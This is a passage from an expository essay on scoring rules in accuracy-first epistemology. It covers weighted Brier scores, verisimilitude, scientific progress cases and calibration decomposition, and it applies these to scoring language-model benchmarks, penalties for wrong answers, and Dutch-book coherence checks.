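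Joyce anticipated a complaint of this kind. Kepler believed that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse, and Copernicus believed that it is a circle. Both were strictly wrong, but Joyce suggested that Kepler was more accurate because his belief supported many more true ones, such as that the Earth's average distance from the sun changes with the seasons. Graham Oddie showed in 2019 that comparing beliefs by how many true ones they support does not work in general. It fails in this example because Copernicus's belief supports just as many true ones as Kepler's.

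Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proposed weighting the propositions unequally. Suppose there are eight planets and an evaluator puts most of the weight on statements of the form "there are at least k planets". The person who thinks there are seven planets is wrong about one of these (k = 8), and the person who thinks there is one is wrong about seven (k = 2 to 8). The measure is still a sum, and a small equal weight on all the other propositions keeps it strictly proper without changing the ranking.

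Oddie argued that no such weighting can fully capture verisimilitude. Schoenfield illustrates his principle of proximity with a world that has three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and a second has credence 0.5 in four and 0.5 in two. Both put all their credence in numbers that are one away from the truth, so the principle implies that the second person can't be more accurate than the first. But under the Brier score on "at least k" statements, the second person's penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the first person's is 1.

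Changing the weights doesn't help, as long as they treat two planets and four planets alike when the truth is three. If a third person is certain that there are two, then on any proposition that separates two planets from four, one of the two certain people has a penalty of 0 and the other has a penalty of 1, an average of 0.5. The hedger's penalty is 0.25. On every other proposition, all three have the same penalty. The hedger therefore does better than the average of the two certain people, and better than both of them if their scores are equal.

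Schoenfield rejects the principle. On her account, a suitably weighted Brier score responds to credence in the actual world, verisimilitude, and how evenly a person spreads credence over certain falsehoods. Suppose two people differ only in which of two worlds gets the larger share of their credence, and the world further from the actual one has all the errors of the nearer one and at least one more. The person who favors the nearer world scores better. Schoenfield argues that all three features matter to someone who doesn't know what decisions lie ahead. That seems right in the planet case, because the person who is certain of four would bet everything on there being at least four, and the hedger would not.

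Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, tries to rescue the connection differently, by scoring only mutually exclusive propositions and setting the weights after the truth is known. But weights that depend on the truth can make the score improper. Suppose an evaluator doubles the weight of a proposition if it turns out true. A forecaster with credence 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 1.4(1 − x)² + 0.3x² for reporting x. This is smallest when x is about 0.82, so she does best by exaggerating her confidence. An evaluator who wants honest credences has to fix the weights before she sees the answers, and the weights can't depend on what the answers turn out to be.

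### Progress that raises the penalty

The history of science has cases like that of the detective who cleared an innocent man and got a worse Brier score. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) describe experiments that eliminated a false hypothesis without showing which of the remaining ones was true. They assign plausible credences to an informed scientist of the time and calculate the Brier penalty before and after each experiment.

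| Experiment | Credence in the truth | In the surviving falsehood | In the eliminated falsehood | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey on whether the liver produces blood, early 1600s | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.33 → 0 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| Semmelweis on childbed fever, 1840s | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0 | 1.66 → 1.81 |
| Foucault on the speed of light in water, 1850 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.76 → 0.95 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.54 → 1.81 |
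| Michelson and Morley on the ether, 1887 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.48 → 0 | 1.38 → 1.69 |
| Studies of the MMR vaccine and autism, from 1999 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.05 → 0 | 0.555 → 0.562 |

Only Harvey's experiment lowers the penalty. Michelson and Morley, for instance, ruled out a stationary ether through which the Earth moves. Either the Earth dragged the ether along with it, which is false, or there was no ether, which is true but hardly anyone then took seriously. Most of the freed credence went to the false possibility. Lewis and colleagues conclude that either the Brier score does not measure accuracy or accuracy is not all that matters in a set of beliefs.

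A defender of the Brier score can say that the scientist was unlucky, because updating on evidence maximizes expected accuracy but sometimes gives a worse result than expected. Lewis and colleagues find it very odd to describe the Michelson–Morley experiment as a mishap. They answer Dunn's point about large errors with the vaccine case, where credence in the surviving falsehood never goes above 0.53. But this is a weak answer, because the penalty there rises by only 0.007, and the larger increases all come from scientists who end up more than 90% confident of something false. Lewis and colleagues also estimated the credences themselves, although they show that a wide range of starting points gives the same result.

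Weighting the beliefs fixes some of these cases. Semmelweis showed that doctors who washed their hands between the dissecting room and the maternity ward greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever. He blamed particles from corpses, when the cause was microbes, but he was right that hands carried the disease. Credence that hands transmit the disease rises from 0.19 to 1. If we put all the weight on that question and on whether microbes carry the disease, the penalty on the two answers and their negations falls from 3.26 to 1.96.

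The same method fails for Foucault. His experiment counted against Newton's theory that light consists of particles and in favour of Huygens's theory that it is a wave. Light in fact comes in discrete units and also behaves like a wave, so each theory was right on one of these two questions. Putting all the weight on them raises the penalty from 1.31 to 1.90. The method can't be used for Michelson and Morley, because if there is no ether, the question of whether the Earth drags it doesn't arise.

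Changing the item score to the enhanced log penalty can make Foucault's experiment count as an improvement. On the four complete hypotheses (particle, wave, both or neither), the penalty falls from 4.91 to 4.69 because, as in the detective's case, only credence in the true hypothesis matters, and it goes up. But a sum over complete hypotheses gives no credit for near misses. Rewarding them requires giving weight to the component questions, where the penalty rises from 3.76 to 5.71. That rise may be correct, because the experiment lowered the scientist's credence that light comes in discrete units from 0.22 to 0.025, which moved her away from the truth on that question.

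### Trivia and deep knowledge

So far, each comparison has been between people with credences in the same propositions. But some people have considered more questions than others, and a sum gives strange results when the number of credences differs. Jennifer Carr pointed out in 2015 that epistemology has a version of Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Talbot builds his argument in *Repugnant Accuracy* on this parallel. If accurate credences are good, and their values add up, then enough barely accurate credences are better than any finite body of knowledge.

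Suppose a credence scores 0.25 minus the squared difference between it and the truth value, so that 0.5 scores zero and certainty in a truth scores 0.25. Being certain of a thousand truths then scores 250. A credence of 0.501 in a truth scores just under 0.001, so 250,251 of these score more. Talbot compares certainty about all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of faint, correct hunches about whether there is a particle at particular points in space and time. He thinks it obvious that no number of hunches is better. If a measure ranks the hunches higher, what it measures is not worth having, and showing that coherent people have more of it would not show that anyone ought to be coherent.

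The ordinary Brier score avoids the conclusion because it only gives penalties, and the penalties for many hunches add up. Subtracting each penalty from 0.25 converts it to a credit. With a fixed list of n propositions, each person's total credit is 0.25n minus their total penalty, so the ranking stays the same. With lists of different lengths, the conversion can reverse the ranking. Using only penalties also leads to absurd results. Someone who is certain of one truth and has no other credences scores as well as someone who is omniscient, and better than someone with credence 0.99 in every contingent truth.

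Averaging fails for the same reason, since the person whose only belief is a truth they are certain of has a perfect average. Refusing to compare sets of beliefs of different sizes also fails, because knowing everything is plainly better than knowing one thing.

Another idea is to give positive scores only to very accurate credences. If the zero point is 0.9, a credence scores 0.01 minus its squared gap from the truth. A credence of 0.89 in a truth scores −0.0021, and certainty in a falsehood scores −0.99. Gaining 472 credences of 0.89 in truths would therefore lower the total more than becoming certain of one falsehood.

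One could also let each credence count for less as the set grows. Suppose we divide the total by the number of credences plus 100, which prevents any number of hunches from being worth more than 0.001. A hundred certain truths are then worth 25/200 = 0.125. Adding a hundred credences of 0.6 in other truths lowers the value to 0.113, while adding a single inaccurate credence, 0.4 in a truth, lowers it only to 0.124. Under this rule, acquiring one inaccurate credence would therefore be better than acquiring a hundred accurate ones.

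Talbot proposes giving boring topics no weight, or an infinitesimal weight, so that no number of trivial credences can equal one interesting one. A small weight is not enough, because even if each hunch counted for a thousandth as much, about 250 million of them would outweigh the thousand certain truths. Many people already think that some things, such as the number of dust motes on a desk, are hardly worth knowing. Ethicists cannot use the parallel solution, because it would mean that some people's lives count for nothing. Talbot leaves open where the boundary between interesting and boring lies, and whether it is sharp. He also accepts that a vast set of faint hunches about interesting topics might still outweigh knowledge, though he finds this easier to believe.

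Talbot proves that accuracy-first epistemology's standard argument for probabilism fails on either version of this solution. If a topic has no weight, a person can have credence 0.7 in a proposition about it and 0.7 in its negation without losing anything, so the dominance argument gives her no reason to be coherent. If the weight is infinitesimal, the argument fails when an interesting proposition is logically tied to a boring one. Any real change to the interesting credence would make it less accurate in some possible world, and no improvement in the boring one could make up for that. Pettigrew preferred to accept the repugnant conclusion and to judge a person's rationality only by comparing her credences with other credences in the same propositions. Talbot replies that Pettigrew overlooked the option of treating some topics as boring.

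An evaluator has an easier task because she usually gives every model the same finite list. Suppose it has 100 deep questions and 1,000 trivial ones. With equal weights, a model that gets all the deep questions and 500 trivial ones right scores 600, and a model that gets no deep questions and 700 trivial ones right scores 700. If trivial questions keep a weight of 1, any weight above 2 on the deep ones reverses the ranking. The problem of unequal lists returns only when models may leave questions blank, and the score for a blank then has the same role as Talbot's zero point.

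### Infinitely many propositions

Sums can also fail when there are infinitely many propositions. *Infinite Opinion Sets and Relative Accuracy*, by Park and Jung, takes an example from Pettigrew in which John knows only that Paul has a favourite natural number. John can have a credence about each number, and if he is coherent, these credences shrink towards zero. Under the score that gives credit for accuracy, almost every credence gets nearly 0.25 for being low in a false proposition, so every coherent person has the same infinite total. Yet if Paul's number is 1, credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are clearly better than the same credences with the first two swapped.

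Penalties handle this case, with totals of about 0.33 and 0.83, but they fail in others. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, considers the propositions that the number is at least 0, at least 1, at least 2 and so on. Credences of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on are coherent, but their squares, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, have an infinite sum, so the Brier penalty is infinite whatever the number is. Someone certain that the number is 0 always has a finite penalty, and so scores better than someone with those credences in every possible case.

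Shrinking weights make the total finite. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, no penalty can exceed 1, and a theorem by James Walsh, which Kelley discusses, restores the link between coherence and dominance. But someone has to put the propositions in order, and the first ten then carry 99.9% of the weight. Kelley (2023) reports in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism* that without such shrinking weights, additive measures on a wide range of infinite sets can't show that any credences are beaten in every possible world.

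Kelley later proposed dropping the single total. Most questions concern only some of a person's beliefs, so she judges credences within contexts where accuracy is well defined. Credences are irrational if, within one such context, some alternative is more accurate in every possible case, provided that other credences avoid this defect in every such context. Incoherence always shows up in some finite group of propositions, where the ordinary theorem applies. Park and Jung keep the whole infinite set but measure the accuracy of one person's credences relative to another's, instead of measuring each separately. For example, the two sets of credences about Paul's number agree from the third number on, so the differences between their scores add up to a finite amount that favours the better set.

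### What unequal weights leave unsettled

Weights work best when an evaluator already knows what she cares about. She can use them to reward near misses about the number of planets, give Semmelweis the credit he deserves and keep trivia from outweighing deep questions. Weights can also produce either ranking in Miller's example, but they don't provide a reason to prefer one. The first theory is ahead exactly when rain and wind together weigh more than the two "if and only if" conditions.

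Changing the weights does not solve every problem. No weighting of the two component questions makes Foucault's result improve the scientist's beliefs about discrete units, and none determines what an unanswered question is worth. Giving a topic zero weight also removes any penalty for contradictions on it. These problems come from the items, the weights or the item score, and abandoning addition would not solve them. When Talbot compares sets of different sizes, the two proposals that give up the sum (averages and shrinking value) do worse than a sum with zero weights.

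## Calibration, a property no single answer has

How much credit a blank answer should get depends partly on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. If the match is close, the model can answer when it is likely to be right and say "I don't know" when it isn't, and users know which answers to check. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether 70% was the correct confidence.

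Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call calibration a "population-level property". In public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. Measuring calibration requires only knowing how confident the model was on each question and whether it was right. The confidence is harder to get. Evaluators can use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, ask the model for a percentage, or infer its confidence from hedges such as "I think". The same model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

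### Binned calibration error

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators group them into bins, such as all answers with confidence between 0.80 and 0.85. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. The root-mean-square version squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more:

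RMS calibration error = √[Σ (n_b/N) · (acc_b − conf_b)²]

Both formulas sum over bins, not individual answers. Suppose a model gives two answers, each with confidence 0.5. If exactly one is right, the calibration error is 0 by either formula. If both are right or both are wrong, it is 0.5. Marks on single answers can't reproduce these errors, for the same reason they couldn't reward consistent answers about Norway and Italy.

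The result also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.82, of which 34 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.86, all of them right. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall into the same bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.84, so the error is 0. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the error is 0.14.

Bins with few answers make a model look worse calibrated than it is, because ECE averages the absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a model gives answers at confidence 0.5, and each has a 50% chance of being right. The expected gap is about 0.19 in a bin of four such answers, and still 0.04 in a bin of 100. With one answer per bin, ECE becomes the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which a model can lower by reporting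 confidence closer to 0 or 1 than its true chance of being right. The root-mean-square version becomes the square root of the average Brier score.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A model that is right on 70% of questions can get a calibration error of zero by stating 70% confidence every time. All its answers land in one bin, where accuracy equals confidence. The user learns how accurate the model is overall, but not which answers to trust. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses this example to argue that calibration is not enough and that evaluators should test coherence too.

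AUROC does detect the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant model gets 0.5, no better than chance. But AUROC can't replace calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that overstates every confidence by ten points has the same AUROC as an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

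Calibration can improve while AUROC gets worse. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that had further training on human preferences. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its 16 attempts that agreed with that answer. With the extra training, the root-mean-square calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498. Someone who looked only at calibration would have called the change an improvement. The figures are rough because the comparison used only 200 questions per task.

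Hedges in ordinary answers are only slightly informative about whether the answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. As a predictor of error, hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

### Calibration inside the Brier score

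The Brier score is a sum over single forecasts, yet it penalizes poor calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split its average into three parts, one of which measures calibration. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let f_k be the probability stated in group k, o_k the share of that group that comes true, and r the share of all the forecasts that come true. The average penalty in group k is

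o_k(1 − f_k)² + (1 − o_k)f_k² = (f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

The first term on the right is the cost of stating f_k instead of o_k. The second would remain even if the forecaster stated o_k. Its average over all the groups is r(1 − r) minus the average of (o_k − r)², because the average of o_k² exceeds r² by exactly the variance of the o_k. Weighting each group by its number of forecasts gives

Brier score = average of (f_k − o_k)² − average of (o_k − r)² + r(1 − r)

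The three parts are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the groups' rates differ from the overall rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives five events a probability of 0.8, and three of them happen, then gives five other events a probability of 0.2, and two of them happen. In each group, the forecast probability differs from the share of events that happened by 0.2, so reliability is 0.2² = 0.04. Half of all ten events happened, and the groups' shares of 0.6 and 0.4 each differ from that by 0.1, so resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is therefore 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.28. Averaging the penalties for the individual forecasts gives the same score, since six penalties of 0.04 and four of 0.64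 add up to 2.80, or 0.28 per forecast.

An additive score can thus contain a set-level property. None of its three parts (reliability, resolution and uncertainty) is additive, because each includes the square of a share, which no sum of scores on single forecasts can produce. But the squares cancel in the total. The o_k² in reliability cancels with the one in resolution, and the r² in resolution cancels with the one in uncertainty.

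A forecaster who stated 0.5 for all ten events would have had a reliability and a resolution of zero, and so a score of 0.25. This is better than 0.28, even though the original forecaster had some information that this one lacked. If the original forecaster had stated 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, she would have scored 0.24.

The total doesn't show how it divides into parts. Suppose someone states 0.9 for ten events, of which seven happen, and 0.1 for ten others, of which three happen. Her score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25, the same as if she had stated 0.5 for all twenty. Users could correct her overconfidence and get useful forecasts, but no correction would make the constant forecasts useful. An evaluator who cares about this difference has to publish the parts.

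When evaluators score a model's confidence in its own answers, r is the model's accuracy. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a Brier score of 0, the best possible. Evaluators therefore have to report accuracy as well.

### Calibration as an axiom

In his 2016 book, Pettigrew made a version of this decomposition an axiom so that he could derive Strict Propriety instead of assuming it. For any set of credences, he defined a well-calibrated counterpart, which replaces each credence with the share of truths among the propositions that have that credence. In the example with ten forecasts, the counterpart of 0.8 is 0.6 and the counterpart of 0.2 is 0.4. Under his axiom, Decomposition, the inaccuracy of a set of credences is a weighted sum of the distance from the credences to their counterpart and the distance from the counterpart to the truth. For the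 ten forecasts, these distances contribute 0.04 and 0.24 to the average Brier score.

Decomposition rules out the plain gap between credence and truth as a measure of inaccuracy. In the earlier example, where one of three propositions is true, credences of 1/3 in each and credences of 0 in each have the same counterpart, 1/3 in each. Decomposition therefore implies that credences of 1/3 are more accurate, but the plain gap is smaller for credences of 0.

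Levinstein agrees that very accurate credences tend to be nearly calibrated, but he thinks accuracy-first philosophers should derive this rather than assume it. First, he doubts that the counterpart is a natural standard of comparison. Suppose someone's only credences are 0.9 in rain on Monday and 0.9 in rain on Tuesday. The counterpart can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 for both days, and with so few forecasts, their closeness to it is little evidence of how good they are.

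Or suppose it rains on 600 of 1,000 days, and a forecaster's credence is always very close to 0.6 but never exactly the same twice. Each credence then forms its own group, so the counterpart is 1 if it rained that day and 0 if it didn't. If she had stated exactly 0.6 every day, her average Brier score would have been 0.24, with none of it due to miscalibration. The tiny differences barely change her score, but all of it now counts as miscalibration.

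In Levinstein's third case, a person has credence 0.7 in each of many propositions about the weather in Bristol, 90% of which are true, and in each of equally many about toadstool biology, 50% of which are true. She is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 0.2 on each subject. This case is the most worrying for evaluators because binning helps with near-identical credences but not with errors that cancel across subjects. As Matta and colleagues point out, a model can be calibrated on a benchmark and badly miscalibrated on part of it.

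Levinstein also objects that calibration is a relation between credences, which fits badly with Pettigrew's claim that credences, unlike the notes of a melody, don't form a whole. If someone has credence 0.5 in X, credence 0.5 in Y, and no other credences, the calibrated counterpart of her credence in X depends on whether Y is true, even if X and Y are unrelated. A calibration axiom also adds a premise about the whole set of credences, whereas the dominance argument derived coherence from the accuracy of single credences.

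His last objection starts from Pettigrew's view that accuracy is the only thing that makes credences good. That view can't be right if calibration is good in itself. If calibration is only a by-product of accuracy, it is odd to build it into the definition of accuracy, because credences can be closer to the truth and less calibrated. Credences of 0.99 in a truth and 0.01 in its negation are almost perfectly accurate but not calibrated, while 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated.

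The best reply replaces Decomposition with a much weaker condition. *Consequences of Calibration* (Williams and Pettigrew, 2023) starts from an example by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He thought that if someone is always going to think the same way about yellow toadstools, it was best for their degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome to equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The paper's Calibration Test generalizes this. It requires that if a person must have the same credence in every proposition in a set, the most accurate credence is the share of those propositions that are true.

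For additive and continuous measures, they prove that passing this test is equivalent to being strictly proper. Suppose k of m propositions are true, and let s(1, q) and s(0, q) be the scores for credence q in a truth and in a falsehood, with higher scores better. Someone with credence q in all of them has a total of k·s(1, q) + (m − k)·s(0, q). Dividing by m gives

(k/m)·s(1, q) + (1 − k/m)·s(0, q)

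This is also the score that someone with credence k/m in a single proposition would expect from reporting q. So k/m is the best value of q in one case exactly when it is the best in the other, and continuity extends the result from fractions to all credences. Decomposition then follows from a theorem of Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, so calibration can be derived from the theory, as Levinstein wanted.

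The test also avoids his counterexamples. It doesn't compare credences of 0.99 and 0.01 with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and it has no implications for a thousand slightly different forecasts. In the toadstool case, it implies only that 0.7 is the best credence for someone who has to use the same one for both subjects, which seems right. But the proof assumes Additivity when it writes the total as k times one score plus (m − k) times another. It therefore gives a good reason for an additive measure to be strictly proper, but no reason for a measure to be additive.

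### Scores that reward guessing

Most benchmarks ignore confidence and deduct nothing for errors, so they reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why language models produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that even if this text contains no mistakes, a model that can't reliably distinguish valid statements from plausible errors will produce errors. Birthdays, for instance, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

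Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that developers optimize for benchmarks that penalize this. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide suggested that an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model can only raise its expected score by guessing. The survey doesn't establish that these incentives keep hallucinations going, because it covers what benchmarks reward and not how developers respond.

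OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and left 1% blank. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and left 52% blank. The older model has the higher accuracy, though it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting a point for each error puts the newer model ahead, with a score of −4 against −51.

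Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. When the instructions state the penalty, one model can adjust to it and do best at every threshold. Otherwise, a model that guesses readily might do best under a small penalty and a more cautious one under a large penalty.

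This remedy changes the item score and keeps the sum. It is also closely related to the Brier score. Multiply the marks by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and suppose that a model with confidence p answers at every threshold below p. Its average mark over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is p − p²/2 if the answer is right and −p²/2 if it is wrong. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit the formula

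½[y − (p − y)²]

This is half the ordinary accuracy score minus half the Brier penalty. A model that gets everything wrong with 0% confidence now scores zero, where before it oddly scored the maximum.

### Benchmarks that penalize errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with blanks and partly correct answers counting as zero. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.1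 Opus got only 36% right but had the best score, 4.8.

Newer models do much better. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that drops questions that had become too easy, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% right, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, judging by its published figures. If both models kept the same answers under a different penalty, Fable would lead when each error subtracted less than about half a point, and Carbon would lead when it subtracted more. Choosing between them therefore requires judging how much worse an error is than a blank, which depends on what the user needs the answers for.

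Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that are wrong, blank or only partly correct. This rate is not additive, and it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 40 blank, for a rate of 20%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the blanks, it still makes 10 errors, but the rate rises to 50%. A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it was not among the top three on the main score, which means it got fewer than half the questions right.

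Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would instead leave the main score alone and publish a calibration figure beside it, though they consider the two approaches compatible. There is a good case for doing both, because a penalty with one threshold records only whether the model chose to answer. When the penalty for an error is one point, a right answer gets the same mark whether the model was 55% or 99% confident. A user who will act only on near-certain answers therefore still needs to know how often answers given with 99% confidence are right.

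## Coherence across a language model's answers

A benchmark that includes the question "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" but not "Is this drug unsafe in pregnancy?" can't penalize a model that would answer yes to both. Even if the benchmark includes both questions, its total score combines the points lost to the contradiction with those lost to ordinary errors.

Coherence tests directly check for contradictions between a model's answers. The evaluator asks the model several logically related questions, usually in separate conversations so that no answer can influence another, and then checks whether a single assignment of probabilities could have produced all the answers. She doesn't need to know which answers are right, because logic alone determines how they must be related.

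### Checks without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed this method for tasks where nobody can mark the answers, either because the model is better than any human or because the truth isn't known yet. They found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would go up and down over the years, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

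Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into ten checks on forecasts. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had a language model write negations, combinations and conditional versions of them, and asked each forecaster about every version separately. These are the relations that most later tests use:

| Relation | Requirement | Example of a violation |
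|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.6 for A, 0.6 for not-A |
| Rewording | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 0.6 for one, 0.5 for the other |
| Entailment | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A) | 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B given A, 0.4 for both |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) · P(A given B) + P(not-B) · P(A given not-B) | 0.5 for B, 0.8 for A given B, 0.2 for A given not-B, 0.6 for A |

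Paleka and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of a statement and its negation, which should sum to 1. They counted a pair of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites.

### Betting losses as a measure

For negation, the evaluator can report how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 1. Comparing that gap with a violation of the conjunction rule requires a common unit, usually money. The evaluator treats the model's probabilities as prices at which it will buy or sell bets. If the model gives 0.7 to A and 0.7 to not-A, the evaluator can sell it one ticket that pays $1 if A is true and another that pays $1 if A is false, for $0.70 each. The evaluator receives $1.40 and pays out $1, so the model loses $0.40 whether or not A is true.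 A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this is useful for evaluation because, if a search over all possible bets finds no guaranteed profit, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. Answers that pass a list of separate checks may still be incoherent.

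The size of the loss needs a limit on the bets, because doubling every stake doubles the loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no limit and therefore uses Dutch books only as a yes/no test. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap the stakes at one unit in total. Let pᵢ be the probability the model states for event i, let Xᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the stake, negative for a bet against the event. Their measure is

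L = max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(Xᵢ − pᵢ) ]

The inner part is the bettor's worst-case profit, and the outer part maximizes it over the possible bets. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly. In the example above, betting half a unit on each ticket guarantees a profit of 0.20.

L also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. For example, credences of 0.7 and 0.7 become coherent if both fall by 0.2, to 0.5. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces betting measures of this kind to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002, and credits De Bona and Finger (2015) with showing that the betting and distance measures coincide.

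A cap on stakes treats a gap near certainty like a gap in the middle of the scale. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a proposition and its negation miss by 0.1, and so do credences of 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues thought the second pair should count as worse, so they used a market maker whose payments follow a logarithmic scoring rule. If the model gives a to A and b to not-A, the bettor replaces these with coherent probabilities q and 1 − q. Her profit is ln(q/a) + ln(q/(1 − b)) if A is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − q)/b) if it is false. Choosing q to make the two equal guarantees her

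−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

The betting profit is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Whichever way the question turns out, the coherent probabilities do better than the original ones by the same amount under the logarithmic score. The profit therefore measures only the avoidable part of a penalty.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learning. A model's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing each possible piece of evidence, weighted by the probability it now assigns to each piece. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that today's forecast and this average give to any outcome. A bettor who trades before and after the evidence arrives can guarantee a profit of at most D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, which is a fifth when D is 0.25.

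### How incoherent are current models?

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, given its previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked separately about each of the 14 events these ranges can form. In one bad case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either, when the last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. At odds set by these probabilities, three bets of a third of a unit each guarantee a profit of about 0.011 units.

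The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and 32 differed clearly in accuracy. Part of the reason is probably that nobody can predict daily stock returns well, so the models had little room to differ in accuracy.

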